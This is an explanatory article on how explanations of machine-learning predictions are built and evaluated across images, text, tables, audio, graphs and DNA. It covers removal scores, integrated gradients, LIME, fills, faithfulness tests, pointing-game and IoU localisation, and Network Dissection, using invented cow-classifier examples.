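# What counts as a meaningful explanation in images, audio, text, graphs, tables and genomic sequences

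## What is an explanation of a prediction, and what makes it good?

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input (a photograph, a sound recording, a sentence, a molecule drawn as a graph, a row of a table, a stretch of DNA) and returns a prediction, such as "cow", "positive review" or "a protein binds here". Deep neural networks reach their predictions through a chain of arithmetic too long for anyone to follow. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) points out that writing out the whole chain would explain any prediction but would be of no use to a human reader, so researchers in explainable AI look for shorter explanations.

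An explanation has no fixed length or form. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, count as an explanation any information that helps a user understand why a model decides as it does and communicate this to others. Much of the research deals with a narrower kind of explanation, called an attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction. If f is the model and x is the input, f(x) is the prediction as a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to "cow". The attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of x, and applies only to that input.

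### Scoring the parts

The simplest way to score a part is to take it away and see how far the prediction falls:

score of part i = f(x) − f(x without part i)

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) gives this formula as the common core of a wide range of methods. The "part" can be a pixel, a patch of an image, a window of time or a column of a table.

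Take an invented example. A photograph shows a cow on grass under a blue sky, and a classifier outputs a probability that the picture contains a cow. Here is its output for every combination of the three parts:

| Parts left in the picture | Output for "cow" |
|---|---|
| cow, grass, sky | 0.90 |
| grass, sky | 0.70 |
| cow, sky | 0.30 |
| cow, grass | 0.88 |
| cow | 0.28 |
| grass | 0.66 |
| sky | 0.06 |
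| none | 0.05 |

Removing the cow from the image lowers the classifier's output from 0.90 to 0.70, so the cow's score is 0.20. The grass scores 0.60 and the sky 0.02, so the classifier relied mostly on the grass to detect the cow.

A photograph cannot have missing pixels, so removing the cow means replacing its pixels with something else, such as black, grey, a blur or random noise. This replacement is called the fill, and a different fill can produce different scores. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, argue that what an explanation means depends in large part on what the change to the input means.

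Scoring parts by removing them one at a time also causes trouble when the parts overlap. A different classifier might output 0.90 whenever the picture contains a cow, grass or both, and 0.05 otherwise. If a picture contains both, removing either one leaves the output at 0.90, so each scores zero even though together they account for the entire prediction. "The cow was enough" and "the grass was enough" are both true answers. Camburu shows that even trivial models can have more than one correct explanation for a single prediction, and that popular methods look for different ones without their inventors saying so explicitly.

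Other methods avoid removing parts one at a time. A gradient score measures how fast the prediction changes when a part is changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed this score for images in a single backward pass through the network, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches saliency maps as pictures of these scores. But gradient scores can mislead when a prediction levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient score makes the function's only input look almost irrelevant.

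Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, repair this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

score of part i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′), which in the levelling-off example is the full 0.993.

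A learned mask is the result of a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the prediction collapse, or the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed. The search may use gradients, but only to find the mask, a distinction that *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes explicit.

Different sets of attribution scores can add up to the same prediction, so a correct sum doesn't show that the scores are right. Camburu gives a simple example of scores that add up, in which a model gives "The movie was very good" four stars and the attribution assigns three of them to "good" and one to "very". Sundararajan and colleagues show how the split can vary, using the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, so that the output is 1. Integrated gradients assign all of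 the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value, a method from game theory, assigns half to each input. Both splits add up to 1 and the function is fully known, yet Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Choosing between attributions requires a standard, and researchers use at least three. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the right reasons. Usefulness is whether it helps someone do a task, such as predicting the model's next output.

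Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, mainly demanded that faithfulness be separated from plausibility, after finding that many authors conflated the two. They describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. For that judge, a convincing explanation may be worse than none. Such explanations are easy to produce, because a separate component trained on human-written explanations will learn to write similar ones, with no guarantee that they describe the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

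Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that a test of faithfulness must not use human judgement at all. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. This also excludes labels made by people, and therefore much of normal practice. One common test of an image explanation checks whether it falls inside a box that somebody drew around the object. Sarpong and Commey classify such tests as a mixture of plausibility and faithfulness.

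How useful an explanation is depends on who is using it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call an interpretation relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. They note that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genomics model. One test of usefulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg take from Doshi-Velez and Kim, is forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and predict the model's output. If they do well, the explanation has given them some information about how the model behaves.

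An explanation can help people without being faithful. In a thought experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to what the model used. We therefore can't infer that an explanation is faithful from the fact that people perform better with it.

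### Two ground truths

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth, and checking an explanation requires knowing which one to compare it with. Task ground truth is the parts of the input that determine the correct label. Model ground truth is the parts that drive the model's output, whether or not they determine the correct label.

The invented photograph is correctly labeled "cow" because it contains a cow, so the cow is the task ground truth. But the classifier's output depends three times as much on the grass as on the cow. An attribution that ranks the grass highest therefore matches the model ground truth but not the task ground truth. An attribution that highlights the cow would look excellent at a glance but misrepresent what the classifier relies on.

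Camburu recounts a similar case, in which models predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training records, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because doctors knew these patients were in greater danger and treated them sooner. If a model learns this pattern, a faithful explanation of its output would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. That is medically wrong, but the hospital needs to know the model works this way before relying on it.

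Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation fits the model. Someone debugging a classifier can manage with descriptive accuracy alone. A biologist who wants to learn about cells by explaining a model needs both, because they can't learn about cells from a bad model, however well the explanation describes it.

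Model ground truth is hard to obtain because, with real data, nobody knows what the model used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore build on an existing set of synthetic bird pictures, each assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Some of the training pictures lack a part, so a bird without wings resembles pictures the model was trained on, and the fall in the output when the wings are removed can serve as their true importance. This is a sensible fix for the problem of fill, but the "truth" is still calculated with the removal formula from above, so when two parts can stand in for each other, both still get a score of zero.

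### Testing faithfulness without knowing the answer

For ordinary data, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. If the highly scored parts drove the prediction, removing them should greatly change it, and keeping only them should preserve it.

Deletion and insertion curves apply this idea step by step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed both in *RISE*, partly because of cases like the cow. A classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, they note, and judging the explanation against a box drawn around the car would then penalise a correct explanation. Deletion removes the parts in order of score, highest first, and plots the prediction after each removal. A smaller area under the curve is better, because it means the prediction fell quickly. In the invented photograph, an attribution that ranks grass first gives the outputs 0.90, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.05. If each part counts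 as a third of the picture, the area is 0.28. An attribution that ranks the cow first gives 0.90, 0.70, 0.06 and 0.05, with an area of 0.41. Insertion starts from an empty picture and adds the parts back in the same order, so a larger area is better. The area is 0.67 for grass first and 0.55 for cow first. Both curves therefore favour the attribution that ranks grass first, which people would find odd.

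The fill affects these scores too. Petsiuk and colleagues found that adding an oval patch to a plain canvas could make a classifier label it a balloon, so for insertion they started from a blurred picture. For deletion they used a flat colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch used to contain. The two scores can also favour different maps. On a thousand test photographs, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reported better deletion scores for finer maps and better insertion scores for coarser ones. It favours deletion because deletion begins at the real picture and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion begins at an artificial one. The argument is fair, though the paper's own method did best on deletion.

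Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ask for a selection of parts instead of a full ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting words, define them for a selection r as follows:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the selected parts should lower the prediction a lot. But sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, since the prediction should change little when only those parts are kept. If r is the grass, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.66 = 0.24. If r is the cow, they are 0.20 and 0.62, which are both worse.

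An explanation that selects the whole input gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero but is worthless, so the size of the selection needs a limit. DeYoung and colleagues suggest the average number of words that people marked in each dataset, but this makes a test of the model depend partly on how people mark words. For their main comparison, they avoid this by averaging over selections of several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

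That comparison shows how far faithfulness and plausibility can diverge. It included attention weights, which are numbers inside some networks that control how much each word feeds into the result, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the input. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is the maximum), while LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). A random ordering of the words scored 0.259 for agreement, so LIME agreed with people hardly better than chance. LIME was more comprehensive on all seven datasets, and attention was closer to the human marks on five of them.

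These tests can mislead because a text with missing words, or a photograph with a grey square, may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the prediction may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of separated the effects of strange inputs from those of flaws in the model or the attribution method. One proposed remedy, which Sarpong and Commey regard as among the more defensible, is to delete the top-scored parts from the whole dataset, train a new model on what remains, and check that its accuracy drops further than after random deletions. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests the new model instead of the one that needed explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for graded measures of faithfulness in place of a yes or no. Six years later, the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with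 Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which the result can vary with the task and the model.

These difficulties apply across kinds of data. A researcher can score the parts of an image, a sound, a text, a graph, a table or a genome, then delete the top-scored parts and measure how much the prediction falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran versions of this removal formula on silhouettes, time series and tables. Yet researchers who work on images often want the scores to highlight the object, those who work on DNA want them to highlight a pattern that a protein is known to bind, and those who work on tables require neither. If the scores come from the same few formulas, why do researchers accept such different scores as explanations?

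## What are explanations made of in each kind of data?

Before a method can score the parts of an input, somebody has to decide what the parts are. The invented photograph had three obvious ones: a cow, some grass and a sky. But an image classifier receives only a grid of pixels, 65,536 of them in a picture 256 pixels high and wide, each with a value for red, green and blue. If an attribution gives one brown pixel a score of 0.002 for "cow", the reader learns nothing, because the same brown could come from a cow, a fence or a puddle. A single sample of an audio recording is just as uninformative, since it gives only the height of the sound wave at one instant, and a recording usually contains thousands of samples per second.

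A word usually means something by itself, like "excellent" in a film review, and so does a column headed "age" in a table of patients. People chose those words and columns because they stood for something. But a camera or a microphone takes readings at evenly spaced points, whatever is in front of it, and anything a person would recognise covers many of those points.

### Switches for the parts of an input

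An explanation can use different units from the model it explains. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, study the translation between the two sets of units, which they call an interpretable representation. It is most often a binary vector, whose ones and zeros record which human-readable concepts are present. The original input is represented by all ones, and changing a one to a zero removes that concept.

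For text, the concepts can be the words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if removed. "The movie was very good" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and "The movie was very" becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). For images, an algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels into segments, often called super-pixels, and each segment is marked 1 or 0 in the same way.

Tables are harder to describe with on/off switches. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food with 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams. If the concept is "exactly 70 grams", then foods with 0 and 100 grams both count as lacking it, which isn't how people think about sugar. The usual approach is therefore to divide the column into ranges, such as below 40, 40 to 80, and 80 or above. The switch is on when a food falls in the same range as the one being explained. This is easier to read, but "off" still covers both foods with very little sugar and foods with a lot.

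Sokol and Flach complain that many explanation tools adopt a default representation with little thought, even though it determines which question the explanation can answer. With the ranges above, an explanation can show whether it matters that the sugar is between 40 and 80 grams rather than outside that range. A representation can also make some predictions impossible to explain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No choice of image segments can explain that prediction, because every segment has the sepia tone.

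### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on switches of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Choose the units and write the input as a list of ones.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off units at random, with the number left on also random.
3. Turn each copy back into a real input, such as a sentence with words missing or a photograph with segments covered, and record the model's prediction for it.
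4. Fit a linear model to these predictions, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, let z′ be a list of switches, z the altered input that it produces, and f(z) the model's prediction. LIME looks for coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …

and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly distant copies lose influence. LIME also limits how many units may have a non-zero coefficient, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

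The invented photograph has only eight combinations of parts, so we can try them all. If every combination counts equally, the linear fit gives 0.61 to the grass, 0.22 to the cow and 0.02 to the sky, close to the scores from removing one part at a time. The two methods differ more on the other classifier, which needs only the cow or the grass. Removing one part at a time gave both a score of zero, but LIME gives each about 0.43, because some of its copies lack both and the output falls sharply for those copies. If a copy's influence halves with every part it has lost, the two scores drop to 0.28. Both sets of scores are correct for different choices of how far from the original picture to look, and the user makes that choice by setting σ.

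Readable units can make a bad model easy to spot. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training set. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A reader can spot this problem in a list of words, but not in a list of the numbers that many classifiers use internally to represent words.

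Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, separate LIME into three replaceable components: the representation, the sampling of altered copies, and the model fitted to them. They argue that for images and text, the sampling has to happen on the switches, because a random grid of pixels or a random string of characters would be meaningless. For table rows, one can draw new values for the columns directly. LIME's representation and sampling therefore have to be adapted to each kind of data.

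### The units side by side

The table below lists the usual units. Many audio models work from a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. Each cell of the chart covers a narrow band of pitch for a short time. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds.

| Data | Small unit | Larger unit | Usual way to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
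| Image | pixel | segment | cover it with a colour, blur or noise |
| Audio | time-frequency cell | separated source, such as a voice or drums | silence it |
| Text | word | phrase or topic | delete it or put in a placeholder |
| Graph | node or edge | subgraph, such as a ring of atoms | delete the edge or blank the node |
| Table | range of values in a column | whole column | put in another value |
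| DNA | base (A, C, G or T) | motif | mutate it |

In text and tables, the small units are often readable already. In images, audio, graphs and genomic sequences, a reader generally needs larger units, which some procedure has to find. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by data type and lists "concept attribution", which scores an idea such as stripes, only under images.

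Larger units can help with text and tables too, especially when comparing explanations across a whole dataset. *MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) uses ranges of values for tables, recurring visual patterns for images and topics for text. It uses topics rather than single words because "good" and "great" express much the same sentiment, and treating them separately would split one reason across many entries.

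### When is a unit meaningful?

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, call their unit of explanation a concept. They say a concept isn't easy to define precisely, so they list three properties it should have. A concept is meaningful if an example of it makes sense on its own and different people give it similar meanings. It is coherent if its examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. It is important for a class if the model needs it to predict that class correctly.

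To find such concepts, they took 50 photographs of each of 100 classes, such as "police van", and cut each photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. They ran every segment through the image classifier Inception-V3 and grouped the segments that produced similar activity inside it. Each group became a concept. They measured a concept's importance as the share of the class's images for which the prediction rose when they nudged the classifier's internal representation towards that concept.

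Ghorbani and colleagues then tested the first two properties on about 30 people. Participants picked the odd one out among six images correctly 99% of the time for the discovered concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They also preferred a real concept to a random set of segments 95.6% of the time. They agreed less on what to call a concept, with 56% on average choosing the most common word or a synonym.

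All of this work used images. Ghorbani and colleagues explain that automatically grouping pixels into meaningful units is simple in images, and they leave text to future work. How well would their definition apply to other kinds of data?

Most words easily meet the first requirement, though "not" and "very" mean little without another word to modify. Coherence has to be redefined, because it depends on examples looking alike. "Good" looks more like "food" than like "great", so examples in text have to be similar in meaning. In DNA they would have to be similar in function, since two copies of a motif can differ in some letters and still bind the same protein.

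The bigger difficulty is the phrase "different people". A separated drum track would probably do well in a naming test with ordinary listeners, but a DNA motif would fail with almost anyone except a biologist, and a ring of atoms needs someone who knows chemistry. A column headed "V14" would fail with anyone who lacks the key to the table, even if the model relies on it heavily. So the definition carries over only once we specify who the readers are and what kind of similarity they care about.

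Importance transfers most easily to other kinds of data because it concerns the model, not the reader. Yet Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate it by saying that the object is necessary and the background colour is not, which is a claim about the task rather than the model. The invented cow classifier needs the grass in the background. Similarly, in Ghorbani and colleagues' results for basketball photographs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they examined.

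### Words can go, pixels have to be replaced

Once the units are chosen, the method has to switch them off. How it does this differs between kinds of data, for reasons that have little to do with the reader. Sokol and Flach point out that text classifiers accept inputs of different lengths, so a word can be deleted. An image classifier needs replacement pixels, and a model for tables usually needs a value in every column. They note that these requirements come from the models, not the representations.

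Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, are less optimistic about text. They say that omitting words from a tokenized sequence (text cut into the pieces a language model reads) is often infeasible, and they replace each missing word with the string "UNKWORDS". Many models will accept the shorter sentence, as Sokol and Flach say, but that doesn't make it a neutral input. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning, and deleting "movie" from "the movie was good" leaves "the was good", which few people would write.

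With images, the colour used to fill covered segments can determine the result. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph of a husky that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered all the segments but one. The probability fell only to 77% when they filled each covered segment with its own mean colour, but to 9% when they used black. The removal formula therefore gives the covered segments a combined score of 0.06 with the mean colours and 0.74 with black. The 2024 version reports slightly different figures (84%, 78% and 15%) and adds a third fill, a separate random colour for each segment, which gave 56%.

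The mean colour had so little effect because it left a mosaic of the dog. A segment of nearly uniform colour barely changes when its average replaces it, and the borders between segments still trace the dog's outline. This matters for LIME in particular because, according to Sokol and Flach, it fills covered segments with their mean colour, although Ribeiro and colleagues describe them as "grayed out".

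Sokol and Flach found the same pattern as with the husky when they repeated the test on 100 photographs with eight fills. They cut each picture into between 5 and 40 segments and covered more and more of them. The mean colour consistently changed the prediction least, and the gap grew as the segments got smaller. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink had similar effects. Sokol and Flach conclude that explanation methods should avoid the mean colour.

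That conclusion seems sound for the mosaic problem, but the measurement treats a larger change in the prediction as a sign that the fill removed more information. The change may instead come from the strangeness of the covered picture. In a brain scan example from Sridhar and colleagues, a classifier correctly output "tumor" for the full scan and for a version showing only some of the relevant areas. It output "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

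### The search for a natural fill

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi tried to avoid strange pictures by making changes that resembled something a camera might plausibly produce. They had no model of how photographs come about, so they compared a constant colour, random noise and blur as substitutes. As *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) notes, they recommended blur, which removes detail without introducing hard edges.

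Their method doesn't start from fixed segments. It searches for a mask, a map of how strongly to blur each pixel, that minimises

λ × (amount of the picture blurred) + f(the blurred picture)

Here λ sets the balance between a small region and a low prediction. Without further restrictions, the search can lower the prediction by adding unnatural marks instead of hiding the object. In a photograph containing a pole, with a constant colour as the fill, the mask left the pole uncovered and put sharp marks in the sky, which were enough to make the classifier fail. Fong and Vedaldi therefore made the mask coarse (28 by 28 cells for one network), penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search so that it couldn't depend on exact pixel positions. Like the segments in LIME, these restrictions force the explanation into patches large enough for a person to recognise.

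The resulting masks could be tested. For a photograph of a truck, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the "truck" score rose from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from their own mask lowered it considerably. Choosing λ was still awkward, and *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaced it with a fixed mask area. The newer method finds the best mask of each size, then picks the smallest one that keeps the output above a chosen level.

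But blur, like the husky's mean colours, leaves the broad shapes and colours behind. Fills that destroy information tend to look unnatural. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) even favours a fill of zeros because it considers the resulting pictures the most pleasing. Sokol and Flach would like to replace covered segments with whatever one would expect in the background, but they consider this hard to automate because it works mostly when each segment contains one complete object. Sridhar and colleagues add that methods that generate realistic content can introduce artefacts of their own.

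Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's output instead of changing the fill. They call the distortion missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with units missing at random. Their correction, MCal, replaces the model's raw class scores z with Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the corrected output for an altered input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. In their tests, MCal reduced the bias on medical images with black patches, medical questions with placeholder words, and medical tables with missing values set to the column's mean.

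On brain scans, the correction also improved the sufficiency of explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because MCal's training pushes the output for altered inputs towards the original prediction, and sufficiency scores improve when the two are closer. The training does this even when the altered scan no longer contains the tumour. The scores also describe the corrected model, so a hospital that runs the original would get explanations of a slightly different classifier.

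## Why are image explanations judged by whether they find the object?

When a researcher covers part of a photograph and the classifier's score drops, it is hard to know whether the covering removed evidence the classifier was using or just made the picture unusual. Researchers can also test an explanation without changing the photograph, because people have already drawn boxes or outlines around the objects in many photographs. They can compute an attribution map for "cow" and check whether the high scores fall on the cow. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* describes this comparison as a common way to evaluate attribution methods.

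This kind of test is called a localisation criterion. It takes little work, since the annotations already exist and a program can score fifty thousand maps without anyone looking at them. Its several versions give high scores to different maps.

### Scoring a map against a marked region

The pointing game keeps only the highest-scoring pixel. If that pixel lies on an object of the right class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

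accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* and averaged the accuracy over classes. They told each method which class to look for, so the result doesn't depend on whether the classifier recognised the object.

One pixel is very little of a map. *Score-CAM* (2019) proposed an energy-based pointing game that uses all the scores:

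share inside = (sum of scores inside the box) / (sum of all scores)

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions. The researcher first keeps only the pixels that score above some threshold, then computes

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

It equals 1 when the map and the marked region match exactly, and 0 when they don't touch.

Suppose a cow covers 100 pixels of a small picture. A map that highlights 80 pixels, 60 of them on the cow, has an IoU of 60 / (80 + 100 − 60) = 0.5. A map that highlights ten pixels on the cow's ear has an IoU of 10/100 = 0.1, even if the classifier used only the ear. The table adds two more maps. It assumes that all highlighted pixels have nearly equal scores, and that the highest-scoring pixel is on the cow whenever the map overlaps the cow.

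| Highlighted pixels | Pointing game | Share inside | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, of which 60 on the cow | hit | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10, all on the ear | hit | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 200, the whole cow and 100 around it | hit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80, all on the grass | miss | 0 | 0 |

The ear map is the best of the four by one measure and nearly the worst by another. The grass map fails every measure, although grass is the correct explanation for the invented classifier that scored the grass at 0.60, the cow at 0.20 and the sky at 0.02. A map that matched those scores exactly would put only 0.20/0.82 = 0.24 of its total on the cow.

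Zhang and colleagues found that the two measures ranked two versions of their own method in opposite orders. The plain version sends a signal for one class backwards through the network, along connections with positive weights only, and divides it at each step according to how much each unit contributed. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves what sets an elephant apart. On the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with twenty classes of object, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version 79.3%. They then drew boxes around the high-scoring areas in about 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, another collection, and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the true box was below 0.5. The contrastive version was wrong 57.0% of the time and the plain version 38.7%. The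 contrastive maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object. These figures come from GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, but the reversal follows from what counts as success on each measure, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear with newer networks.

A high score can also mean very little, because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph. Always pointing at the centre, without using any model, scores 69.5% on the same PASCAL VOC pictures. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the attribution methods compared, scored 68.1% on one of the networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a difficult subset, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the picture and something from another class is present. Pointing at the centre scores 42.6% there.

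*Score-CAM* has a similar problem. It tested explanations on 500 ImageNet photographs, leaving out any in which the object filled more than half the picture. Its own method put 63.7% of the total score inside the box around the object, and plain gradients put 41.3% there. The 41.3% is hard to interpret because a map that scored every pixel equally could put up to 50% inside the box, depending on the box's size. RISE came last with 36.3%. It builds its map by adding up random masks, which spreads some score over most of the picture, and the RISE paper had argued against judging explanations by boxes.

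### A test borrowed from object detection

This practice comes largely from attempts to train classifiers to find objects without hand-drawn boxes. Drawing boxes is slow, whereas labelling a photograph "contains a cow" takes a moment. If a classifier trained only on such labels produces maps that highlight cows, it can be used to locate them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* already used gradient maps in this way in 2013. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to produce maps that were good for localisation, beyond visualising and explaining a classifier's decision. For that purpose, a map is correct if it matches the box around the object.

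A map that highlights something other than the named object may not be wrong as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues show failures in which the map for "sink" settles on the faucet and the map for "skis" on the ski poles. They attribute these failures to how often the objects appear together. But if the classifier learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map accurately shows what the classifier relied on. In the same paper, the map for "father" concentrates on the child in the photograph, but here the researchers treat the mismatch as a discovery about what the classifier had learned.

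*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) measures a map's agreement with the people who drew the boxes separately from its relevance to the classifier. It uses the pointing game to measure agreement and a test that alters the highlighted pixels to measure relevance. When a map scores well on relevance but badly on agreement, the classifier has probably learned something effective that a person wouldn't expect.

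### Labels that have a place

Localisation works best when the label names something that occupies a place in the picture, people can mark that place without knowing anything about the model, and the evidence is all in one patch. A box around scattered evidence would include a lot that doesn't matter.

"Cow" fits all of this well, but "bedroom" doesn't, because the evidence might be a bed, a lamp, a curtain and the way they are arranged. The same problem arises with "blurry", with "striped" when the stripes run across the whole picture, and with "retro", which one model applied to photographs because of their sepia tone. If an annotator marks the entire picture for such labels, every map scores a hit in the pointing game and its total falls entirely inside the marked region. The IoU then measures only how much of the picture the map covers.

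Evidence can also be something missing. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trained a network to say whether half of a handwritten digit was missing. An annotator could reasonably draw a box around either the remaining half or the blank space where the other half should be. Boxes also fit scattered evidence poorly. If a classifier recognises bicycles by their wheels, a box around both wheels also includes the frame, the rider's feet and some road. Many attribution methods penalise scattered masks, which makes their maps look more like marked objects regardless of what the model used.

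Because this depends on the label, the same photograph can be suitable for the test under one label and unsuitable under another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that people, not the data, define the task. A picture of a dog in a bamboo forest can be labelled "dog" or "bamboo forest".

Annotators conveniently need no knowledge of the model, but their boxes therefore record task ground truth, meaning where the object is. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes earlier work in which image classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a "herd of sheep" in an empty, hilly landscape. A box around the animal is the wrong standard for judging an explanation of such a classifier.

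### The same test inside a network

A convolutional network, the usual image classifier in the 2010s, passes a picture through layers of units. Each unit produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds at each place in the picture. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied the localisation test to these maps to try to name what each unit responds to.

They first assembled a set of pictures called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and scenes, and in which a program had assigned a colour name to every pixel. They then ran every picture through the network and, for each unit, found the threshold that its response exceeded at only 0.5% of all places. Enlarging the unit's map to the size of the picture and keeping what lay above the threshold gave a region, which they compared with the marks for every concept:

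IoU of unit and concept = (sum of shared areas over all pictures) / (sum of combined areas over all pictures)

A unit took the name of the concept with which it had the highest IoU, such as "lamp", if that IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it if they share eight pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed how many units were named but not which networks had more named units.

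They also asked people whether the names fitted. Participants saw 15 pictures for each unit, with the strongest responses highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Participants accepted 71% of the automatic names in the network's last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the names that people had written. These percentages cover only the units that people had already found interpretable.

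Two networks can make identical predictions even if one has far fewer units that match nameable concepts, such as "lamp" or "wheel". Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of a network's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of all the old ones. The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, so the predictions stay the same, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

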